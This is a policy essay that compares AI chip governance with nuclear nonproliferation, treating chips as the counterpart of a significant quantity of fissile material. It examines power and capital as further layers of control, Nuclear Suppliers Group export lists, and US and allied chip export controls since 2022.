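Finished chips are harder to track. Sastry and colleagues point out that they are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might detect nuclear material, and inspectors can't use the many techniques that match radiation to a sample's exact composition. Customs officers would have to find a box of chips among millions of other boxes of electronics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from production as well as watching for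 new data centres. Watching data centres may be enough for a government that regulates its own companies, but when states distrust each other, one might build a secret site.

### An AI "significant quantity"

A monitor should worry about losing enough chips to train a model with some dangerous capability within a set time. That number of chips would be the counterpart of the IAEA's significant quantity.

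Take a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, like the H100, with a developer who achieves 40% of that for 90 days. Each chip then contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

If the dangerous capability takes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, dividing that total by the number of operations each chip performs during the run gives about 160,000 chips. This run size is five times the reporting threshold that the US government set in 2023 and revoked in 2025. It is only an example, since nobody has shown that danger begins at any particular size.

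That looks like an easy target for monitoring. Makers ship millions of AI chips a year, so 160,000 would be a few per cent of one year's production. By comparison, a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is about one part in 60,000 of the world's stock, based on a 2008 estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. A chip register could contain many errors and still reveal a loss of 160,000 chips.

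The figure does not stay put, though, because algorithmic efficiency improves. If g is the yearly improvement, the number of chips after y years is the original number divided by g to the power of y:

| Years from now | Chips needed if methods improve 3-fold a year | Chips needed if methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 54,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 4,500 |
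| 3 | 6,000 | 740 |

If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen as fast as the compute needed for training, the IAEA's fixed figure of 25 kilograms would have dropped within two years to 2.8 kilograms at the slower rate, or 700 grams at the faster one. Weapon designers did learn to use less material, as the change from the Hiroshima bomb to the Nagasaki bomb shows, but the physics of the chain reaction limits how little they can use. No one knows of a comparable lower limit on the compute needed for training.

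Faster chips reduce the number further. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, does a little over twice as many operations a second, which cuts the 160,000 to about 71,000 even without better methods. A rule based on chip counts would therefore need a conversion rate between chip models, much as the IAEA counts the uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium instead of its total weight.

Waiting for better methods can also help. With only 20,000 of the H100-type chips, a developer would need about 720 days for the run. If methods improve threefold within a year, a developer who waits that year before starting would need only 240 days for the run, and would finish almost four months earlier than one who started at once.

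### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually estimate the rate of algorithmic improvement by taking a fixed level of performance and comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

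Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the standard estimate for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of systems from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so the table's 6-fold column is slightly above their range. In the example, the central estimate leaves 20,000 chips after two years, and the range runs from about 49,000 down to 5,700.

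That interval is already wide, and the true uncertainty is probably wider. The estimate is based on how well a model predicts text, and it ends in 2023. Since 2024, a growing part of progress has come from later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, and from letting it work longer on each answer. The estimate misses most of this progress, so it may be too low for the capabilities that worry governments.

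However, Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retested individual innovations and found that much of the gain depends on scale. The change to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves a far larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one. They conclude that progress for small models has been much slower than people had assumed. If that is right, the bottom rows of the table overstate the gain, because somebody with 740 chips would get less of it than the largest developers do.

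Laws that rely on compute thresholds have so far not addressed this problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, and Ansari describes a recommendation to raise that figure to 10²⁶. Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only the few largest systems of their day, which keeps the burden on the biggest companies. A threshold modeled on the IAEA's significant quantity would have to fall instead, because it marks how much is enough for a dangerous result. To keep catching models as capable as today's example run, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ would have to fall in two years to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ at the 3-fold rate, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ at the 6-fold rate. Each cut would cover more developers, including universities and start-ups with no interest in building frontier models.

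### Running a model, and training it in pieces

Developers also need chips to run models, a process called inference, but running one copy takes far fewer chips than training. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion weights, a chip running at a tenth of its peak 10¹⁵ operations a second produces about 500 tokens a second. A server with eight such chips could run about 80 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. The 160,000 chips that trained the model could run about 1.6 million copies.

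Anyone who obtains a finished model can therefore use it with very few chips, and controls on training no longer restrict them. But how much work the model can do still depends on the number of chips. A small group that wants help with one weapon design may need only a server, while a government that wants millions of automated programmers or researchers needs data centres. So Belfield counts both training and large-scale inference among the reasons states would accept conditions in return for chips.

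Distributed training, in which developers split one run among several sites, is a different kind of threat. Chips in a run normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, which is why developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that one such method, DiLoCo, matched the usual results with about 500 times less communication in tests with eight groups of chips. The start-up Prime Intellect used a related method in 2024 to train a model of 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that run took about 6 × 10²² operations, about one 8,000th as many as the example run. Scaling the method up is an open engineering problem, and inefficiencies would tend to raise the number of chips needed. Because distributed training removes the need for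 a large, visible building, it strengthens the case for tracking the chips themselves.

### Can anyone be kept out?

The critics writing in AI Frontiers reject the comparison, arguing that AI has "no equivalent excludable input", meaning nothing that suppliers can reliably withhold. They regard the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. They accept that the supply of chips is now highly concentrated, but they cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China, the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up, and improvements in methods that make the newest chips less important. If openly released models that trail the leaders slightly are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, then controlling the very best chips won't prevent most of the uses that matter.

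Part of the contrast they draw is too sharp. They say nuclear technology depends on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials, but enrichment was a greater barrier than ore, and it too consisted of industrial skill, which leaked and which other states eventually acquired. Smuggling shows that a control leaks, not that it has failed. A leak of 25 kilograms of uranium is a disaster, but whether chip smuggling is as serious depends on how the number of smuggled chips compares with the 160,000 or 18,000 that a run would take, and on whether one buyer can gather them in one place.

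Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, is also sceptical, though he credits safeguards with giving real confidence that states do not divert material. He knows supply controls from his own research, having surveyed the makers of nuclear dual-use goods with another researcher. Two other critics, Klyman and Piliero, concede more. They think governments can control who builds the most advanced models, because few countries make suitable chips. But they doubt that anyone could contain such a model after its release, and note that people can already download many models only one generation old.

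Supporters of chip controls answer that the developers with the most chips can use better methods too, and that these leaders keep advancing while others catch up to today's capability. According to Ansari, the compute used in the largest runs has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. If that continued for two years, the leading run would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations, or 2.6 million of the chips in the example. Matching today's best model would by then take 18,000 chips at the 3-fold rate. The leading run would therefore need about 140 times as many chips, and whoever controls the supply decides who can get them.

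This reply is good if the danger comes from being ahead, as it might in a contest between great powers or with a system more capable than any before it. It does little about a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, because people with few chips will eventually be able to reach that level.

How much time is a matter of arithmetic. If a follower has k times fewer chips than the leader, and methods improve g-fold a year for both, the follower matches the leader's present model after

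years = log k / log g.

With a tenth of the chips, the delay is 2.1 years at the 3-fold rate and 1.3 years at the 6-fold rate. With a hundredth, the delays are 4.2 and 2.6 years. The formula assumes that the follower learns of new methods at once and gains as much from them as the leader does. Secrecy would lengthen the delay, as would the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found. The delay would be shorter if the follower had faster chips.

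The two camps disagree less on this point than they seem to. The critics in AI Frontiers accept that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and think the real policy question is how to use that time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that control over compute may influence when and how people get a capability more than whether they get it. Governments would then have to use the delay to prepare for the capability to spread widely, for instance by using the strongest systems for defence while few others have them.

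## Could power and capital serve as further layers of control?

Chip controls mostly buy time, so governments have a reason to look for other inputs that could share the work. Every chip in a training run draws electricity, and somebody has to pay for the chip and the building around it. On the seven questions, however, both inputs do worse than fissile material, and on most of them worse than chips:

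| Question | Electric power | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input necessary? | Yes | Yes, though a developer can rent chips instead of buying them |
| Is it scarce? | In some places, where a new grid connection takes years | Not for the largest firms or rich states. For almost everyone else, yes |
| Is it hard to substitute? | No. Any power station will do | No. Profits, loans, state budgets and stolen money buy the same chips |
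| Can inspectors measure it? | Yes, with a meter, but finding out what the power was for is harder | Yes in audited accounts, no in secret budgets |
| Can outsiders detect its use? | At large sites, yes. Below about 10 megawatts, hardly | For listed companies, yes |
| Do only a few supply it? | No | No |
| Is the amount needed stable? | No | No |

### How much power the example run needs

The example run of 160,000 chips would draw about 225 megawatts (MW), assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An H100 alone draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where the enforcement of AI treaties would break down, uses a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, which would put the run at 160 MW.

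Sites of this size are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. New Carlisle could power four of the example runs at once, and the 2,263 MW site that Microsoft plans to finish in Wisconsin in 2028 could power ten. These ratios are rough, because Epoch AI's figures exclude cooling and it expects about one in five of them to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Still, a regulator who watched only record-breaking sites would miss the run. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any definition of "large" soon goes out of date.

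Electricity use is a better sign of AI training than of uranium enrichment. By Holdren's figures, a modern centrifuge plant that fuels a large reactor needs about 2 MW, less than a hundredth of what the training run draws.

### What gives a large site away

A developer who wants 225 MW of power has to ask a utility for a connection or bring in turbines, and remove the heat. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which still leaves outsiders many months to notice them.

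Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find such sites using mostly public sources. They look in satellite images for the combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. Grid operators announce large new loads. American builders usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the address, the owner and the number of buildings. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which is close to the size of the example run and almost exactly what a permit stated.

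The method can produce errors even when nobody is trying to hide a site. The researchers first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-type chips. At 1 MW the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container. They acknowledge that the evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin, since it comes from one image classifier, which found every facility above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. If methods improve threefold a year, the example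 run falls below 10 MW in 2.8 years, and at the sixfold rate in 1.7 years. A developer who can split the run among many sites could stay below the limit now. With 1,000 chips at each of 160 sites, no site would draw more than 1.4 MW.

Finding a data centre doesn't show what it is used for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. A power meter at a known site might do better. During training, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a program that looks for this rhythm in a whole facility's meter readings. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs when the operator had declared only inference,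 with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of disguised runs, and in small tests the disguise raised the compute needed by 93% to 267%.

Those results come from simulated power readings, and other machinery with a similar cycle causes false alarms. They are still progress since April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use.

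### Why power is a signal and not a control

A government can control an input only if it can withhold it. The example run would use one part in 15,000 of the world's average electricity generation of about 3.5 million MW, which is less than a large aluminium smelter can use. Most countries generate their own electricity, so foreign suppliers cannot withhold it the way an enrichment company can withhold enriched uranium. A developer turned down by a utility can install gas turbines on site, as several AI companies have done. This keeps the load out of the utility's records, but the turbines are visible from above and need an air-quality permit in the United States.

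Power is therefore mainly a detection signal. Governments can use it as a control only at sites they already know about. There, they can attach conditions to a large new grid connection, such as requiring the operator to declare its chips, or switch the site off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a last resort when monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

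*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the European Union already requires data centres to report their energy use if they have at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, or roughly 360 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Declarations can therefore cover much smaller sites than satellites can find, provided that the owners are honest.

### What the example run costs

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including its chips. The site for the example run would then cost

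0.225 × $30 billion ≈ $6.75 billion,

of which about two-thirds, or $4.5 billion, would go on chips, servers and networking. The estimate is rough, because it assumes the same cost per watt for every type of chip.

Few organisations could raise that much, but the largest firms do so routinely. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025, up 84% in a year, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. At the middle of that range, they would together spend $6.75 billion in less than four days.

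Belfield argues, partly on the basis of cost, that governments need to regulate only the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He expects the largest training runs to soon cost tens of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could afford. This argument works for frontier models, but training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year.

Renting lowers the barrier further. The example run takes about 346 million chip-hours, which would cost some $690 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a tenth of the cost of building the site. But only a handful of cloud companies could rent out that many chips at once, and they would know who the customer was.

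Governments have three main handles on capital:

- **Disclosure.** Listed companies already publish their capital spending, and a regulator could ask for it site by site.
- **Lending.** A bank or investment fund can make a loan conditional on the borrower declaring its chips.
- **Investment screening.** A US rule that took effect in January 2025 barred American investors from funding certain Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

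All of these depend on a developer needing someone else's money. A company that builds from its own profits needs no lender, and a state can pay for a data centre out of a secret budget.

### What nuclear finance rules have achieved

Governments have used financial rules against nuclear proliferation for more than twenty years. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to outlaw the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for terrorists and other non-state groups. States must also control funds and services for exports of related goods that would contribute to proliferation.

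*Resolution 1540 (2004) and Proliferation Finance* (Brewer, 2024) examines how many states have complied with the resolution. A 2022 UN review found that 88% of all possible measures against financing were in place, slightly more than in 2016. Only about 58% of states had rules on financing exports, a share that was almost unchanged. Most of the laws included in the count were about terrorism or money laundering rather than proliferation. Brewer, who once coordinated the UN's expert group on the resolution, concludes that states give export finance a low priority.

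In 2012 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, began requiring states to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed for their part in weapons proliferation. This rule, Recommendation 7, covers North Korea. It has also covered Iran again since UN sanctions returned in September 2025, as FATF's *Re-application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* (2025) explains. In 2020 FATF also began requiring states and banks to assess how people might evade these sanctions.

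FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) gives the results of evaluations in 194 countries and territories. Only 13% complied fully with Recommendation 7 on paper, and 16% were clearly effective in practice. The effective share was 45% among FATF's 38 members and 10% among the rest. However, evaluators graded laws and agencies, and nobody knows how much money the rules have kept from weapons programmes. FATF also reports no agreed estimate of how much money got through.

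Known cases of evasion are not encouraging for controls on capital. FATF describes the use of front companies, hidden owners, cryptocurrency and deceptive shipping, and says North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That sum would pay for about 36,000 H100-type chips and their share of a data centre. If methods improved threefold a year, it would cover the whole example run within a year and a half. North Korea would probably find the chips harder to get than the money.

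These rules require banks to look for listed people and goods, rather than to ration capital in general. An AI version would do much the same. For example, a bank might have to stop a payment for controlled chips if the buyer owns no data centre. That would help customs officers and chip makers catch smugglers, but it would still depend on chips being worth controlling. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include financial intelligence, while five include power monitoring.

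### What extra layers add

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes technical limits on chips, systems for tracing them, and legal rules on making and selling them. It compares these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to fall if one leg fails. But extra layers are most useful when the others still hold after one fails, and these three would all fail together if chips stopped being the scarce input.

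Inspectors can compare a company's declaration with a site's power use and capital cost. If a company declares 100,000 chips at a site, the chips should draw about 140 MW and the site should have cost about $4.2 billion. If the meter reads 225 MW and the accounts record $6.75 billion, inspectors have good reason to count the chips.

The accuracy of the comparison depends on the source. At Abilene, Epoch AI's six estimates of each building's power capacity ranged from 139 to 190 MW. An outside estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 1.4 could not reveal that a company that declared 160,000 chips had 224,000. Meter readings and invoices are more precise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

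More layers also make a secret site harder to hide, though by less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. If chip records, power data and financial records each had a 30% chance of missing a site, and the misses were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice, a government that hides a data centre will also keep it off the public grid and pay for it in secret. The misses then tend to happen together, so the chance that all three miss the site is between 2.7% and 30%.

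How far power and capital could stand in for chips depends on why chips had stopped being scarce. If factories multiplied, or a new country learned to make good chips, every chip would still need electricity. If better methods were the reason, the other two inputs would shrink as fast as the number of chips. At the threefold rate, the example run would need:

| Years from now | Power | Cost of the site |
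|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 MW | $6.75 billion |
| 1 | 75 MW | $2.25 billion |
| 2 | 25 MW | $750 million |
| 3 | 8 MW | $250 million |

Layering therefore gives some protection against new chip suppliers and smuggling, but almost none against algorithmic progress. Belfield acknowledges the same weakness in his own proposals, saying they would be much less motivating after large improvements in algorithms or distributed training.

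### When power is scarcer than chips

A country with 300,000 H100-type chips but only 100 MW of power could run about 71,000 of them, so the example run would take 202 days instead of 90. Because the other 229,000 chips would already be idle, a supplier's refusal to sell the country another 100,000 of the same kind would not further limit its computing capacity.

Limits on their quality hold, and even gain. The table assumes that each chip, with overheads, draws twice its own rated power:

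| Chip | Power per chip | Chips that 100 MW can run | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.8 kW | 125,000 | 346 days |
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 202 days |
| B200 | 2.0 kW | 50,000 | 128 days |

A developer with plenty of electricity can make up for older chips by using more of them. When power is short, this isn't possible, and an export ban on the newest chips delays the developer by months.

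Control over grid connections also becomes more powerful, but it belongs to the government of the country where the data centre stands. Nuclear export rules work because suppliers can refuse customers abroad, whereas a power limit is domestic regulation and does little to stop a government that wants the training run to go ahead. A power limit would also affect the United States before China, because China generates more than twice as much electricity and is short of advanced chips.

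Exporters could instead restrict power equipment. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and customers have been waiting years for delivery. Turbine supply looks a little like a chokepoint, but a determined buyer could use smaller engines or solar panels with batteries.

### False alarms and ordinary customers

Many businesses look like data centres in a utility's records because their demand also stays flat day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten mention refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The example run would need that much power after a year of threefold improvement.

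Even a good detector would regularly raise false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Kimpson and colleagues set their false-alarm rate at 0.1% for a full day of observation. At that rate, meters at 1,325 sites would produce about 1.3 false alarms a day, or nearly 500 a year. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 MW could raise the totals to as many as 30,000 data centres and 30 false alarms a day. The true number might be higher, because the 0.1% rate applies to simulated inference and not to factories with regular cycles.

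Financial rules would shift the work to banks. A special review of every project above $6.75 billion would involve few companies. But after three years at the threefold rate, the review would have to begin at $250 million, and an ordinary factory or hospital can cost that much. Banks that fear penalties often drop whole classes of customers because checking them is expensive, and they would find it much easier to drop a university laboratory or a start-up than Microsoft.

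## How do supplier lists work, and how close do chip export controls come?

A project's power use and spending mainly help governments notice it. To keep goods from it, governments need suppliers to cooperate, and nuclear suppliers have had common rules since the 1970s. Under those rules, a country that accepts inspections and first makes certain promises can usually buy reactors, fuel and machine tools. The United States instead began its AI chip controls by targeting a country it did not want to have the chips.

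### How one treaty clause became two lists

The NPT bars members from supplying nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, unless the material comes under safeguards. In 1971, the main exporters set up the Zangger Committee to list the equipment this covers. The list is known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it "triggers" IAEA safeguards on the material that the buyer processes or uses in that item (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

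India's nuclear test of 1974 showed that this was not enough. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and it had never joined the NPT. France, a major exporter, had not joined either. In 1975 France met Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany in London for the talks that led to the NSG. The group published its guidelines, with a trigger list, in 1978.

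The group then did very little for thirteen years, by its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It revived after the discovery that Iraq, an NPT member, had bought industrial goods that were not on the trigger list and used them to build items that were on it. In Warsaw in 1992, the members adopted a second list for dual-use goods and agreed to notify each other when they refused a sale. They also made new nuclear exports conditional on safeguards over all of the buyer's nuclear activities, whereas previously a country could accept inspectors at an imported plant and keep them out of one it had built itself.

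The NSG now has 48 members, but no secretariat and no general budget. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own exporters' applications.

### What a buyer has to accept

The trigger list covers nuclear material, reactors, and the plants and special equipment for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and heavy water. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should approve a sale to a state without nuclear weapons only if the buyer's government:

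- promises not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive
- has a safeguards agreement in force that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities, present and future
- protects the material and facilities against theft and sabotage
- promises that anyone it passes the goods on to will give the same assurances, and asks the supplier's consent first for the most sensitive items.

A supplier that still has doubts about a sale should refuse it. The members added that principle in 1994 for the rare cases where belonging to the treaty does not guarantee that a state will honor it. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, the supplier and buyer governments should agree on other checks, and a buyer that rejects them should return the goods if asked.

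Enrichment and reprocessing exports face stricter rules. The buyer must be an NPT member in good standing with its own export controls, and it normally needs an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. For an enrichment plant, suppliers should also seek a binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20%, and should design the plant to make exceeding that level as difficult as practicable. Where they can, they should withhold the manufacturing know-how so that the buyer can run the plant but not copy it. The industry calls this a "black box" sale.

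The members can also waive their conditions, and in 2008 they did so for India. India was still outside the NPT, had tested again in 1998 and was keeping its weapons, but the United States wanted to trade with it. India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. In return, suppliers could sell it reactors and fuel for the civilian side. The deal put more Indian facilities under inspection, but it also rewarded the country whose test had led to the group's creation. It showed that a large country with a powerful backer could negotiate an exemption from a condition the NSG had made universal sixteen years earlier.

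China used a different gap. The 1992 condition does not apply to agreements a supplier made before it adhered to the guidelines. China joined the NSG in 2004 and later cited an earlier agreement when it sold Pakistan more reactors over American objections.

### One milling machine, from order to licence

The dual-use list has to work differently because its goods have legitimate uses almost everywhere. The 2023 edition contains 70 entries for equipment and materials, including high-speed cameras and detonators.

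Suppose a German manufacturer receives an order for a five-axis milling machine from a foreign firm that says it makes pump parts. Such a machine can cut complicated curved shapes, including parts for centrifuges and weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) would take the German officials through roughly these steps:

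1. **Check the list.** A milling machine is normally on it if it positions its tool to better than 6 micrometres, or has two or more rotary axes for shaping, or can coordinate five axes at once. This one qualifies on its axes alone, however inaccurate it is. It would escape if it could make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or extruder worms.
2. **Get the paperwork.** The buyer states what it will use the machine for and where. It also gives an assurance that neither the machine nor any copy of it will serve a nuclear explosive or a fuel-cycle plant outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, Germany should also secure a right of consent over any resale to a third country.
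3. **Judge the story.** Officials ask whether the machine suits the stated purpose and whether the purpose suits the firm. A pump maker with a foundry is more believable than a trading company with two employees. They also look at the country's safeguards and export controls, and at whether the firm has bought things secretly before.
4. **Look for earlier refusals.** If another NSG member has refused a similar sale, Germany should consult it before approving this one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. It stops a buyer from quietly trying one supplier after another, and it reassures a government that its own refusal will not simply hand the order to a competitor. But the country that refused first has no veto.
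5. **Decide.** Germany alone grants or refuses the licence. Approval also covers the minimum technical information the buyer needs to install, run and repair the machine.

A manufacturer could try to avoid these controls by selling a three-axis machine accurate to 7 micrometres. The list would not cover it, but the "catch-all" clause, which the NSG adopted in 2004, still could. Under that clause, members should require a licence for any item, listed or not, that is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive programme. The clause depends on somebody knowing or suspecting the purpose. The guidelines also call for rechecking machines that narrowly miss the list. A manufacturer that rates a milling model by the average accuracy of five machines should reconfirm that figure every eighteen months if it is 8 micrometres or better.

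IAEA inspectors will not count the machine once it has left Germany, because safeguards cover nuclear material and a milling machine contains none. The German authorities may visit the buyer if the buyer's government agrees. Some machine-tool makers, particularly in Japan, install a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it.

### Where chips and chipmaking tools would go on the lists

An AI version of the two lists would look something like this:

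| Nuclear rule | What it covers | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Nuclear material, reactors, specially designed equipment | Finished AI chips, and servers that contain them |
| Restraint on enrichment and reprocessing | Plants that make fissile material, and the know-how to build them | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and other tools for the most advanced chip factories |
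| Dual-use list | Machine tools, pumps, special steels | High-bandwidth memory, chip-design software, older lithography machines |

Finished chips fit the trigger list only partly. The NSG's list covers items especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing fissile material. AI chips are specialised too, but for a kind of computing that hospitals, banks and weapons laboratories all do, which makes them closer to dual-use items such as the milling machine. The bigger difference from trigger-list items is that selling a chip doesn't trigger inspections, so no inspectorate has any right to see it after it arrives.

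Controls on chipmaking equipment fit the nuclear comparison better. A country that can build its own lithography machines no longer depends on foreign chip factories, much as a country that can build centrifuges no longer depends on foreign fuel. Chips are also black boxes, since a buyer can own 100,000 of them without learning how to make one.

### American rules since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, along with the equipment to make advanced chips there. It intended to refuse nearly all applications. *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (*CyberScoop*, 2023) quotes Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, as saying that AI was "being governed right now by the U.S. government."

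The rule needed a number to separate controlled chips from the rest. Commerce multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800, just under the A100's 4,992, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which could calculate as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added one for performance per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below another new threshold of 2,400.

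| Chip | Score | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Normally refused | Normally refused | Case by case |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free to sell | Normally refused | Case by case |
| H20 | 2,370 | Not yet on sale | Free to sell until April 2025 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,800 | Not yet on sale | Normally refused | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | Not yet on sale | Normally refused | Normally refused |

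Whether the H20 counts as weaker than the H100 depends on what a rule measures. A developer would need about 1.07 million H20s to do the example run of 160,000 H100s in the same 90 days. But memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected in 2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s in China that year. If it did, a year of legal sales came close to the raw computing capacity of the example run, though spread over many buyers.

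Commerce extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The next month it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have covered the whole world. Close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Companies that met security and reporting conditions could have bought more. A country limited to 50,000 chips would have needed 288 days for the example run. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was revoking the rule, just before companies had to comply.

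Policy on China then changed several times in a year. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, and in July it said it would grant them. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. Commerce put this into its regulations in January 2026, opening case-by-case review to chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is under a set limit. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen its users. The combined computing performance of all units of a product sold to China may not exceed half that of the units sold to American customers.

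Permission has not always led to sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and customs officers initially held up the H200.

### What the allies do

American rules reach far beyond American factories. Under the "foreign direct product rule", Washington claims authority over some foreign-made goods if US technology or software helped to make them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the claim covers most of the industry. The four main partners have gone along with it to different degrees:

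- **The Netherlands** has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before, and in 2024 it extended this to two older models.
- **Japan** added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023. Its rules do not name China, but exporters to friendly countries get easier terms.
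- **South Korea** has mostly adapted to US rules instead of writing equivalents. The memory controls bind Samsung and SK Hynix, which also need American permission to bring tools into their factories in China.
- **Taiwan** makes TSMC follow strict rules on its technology, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on a list of companies that need an export licence.

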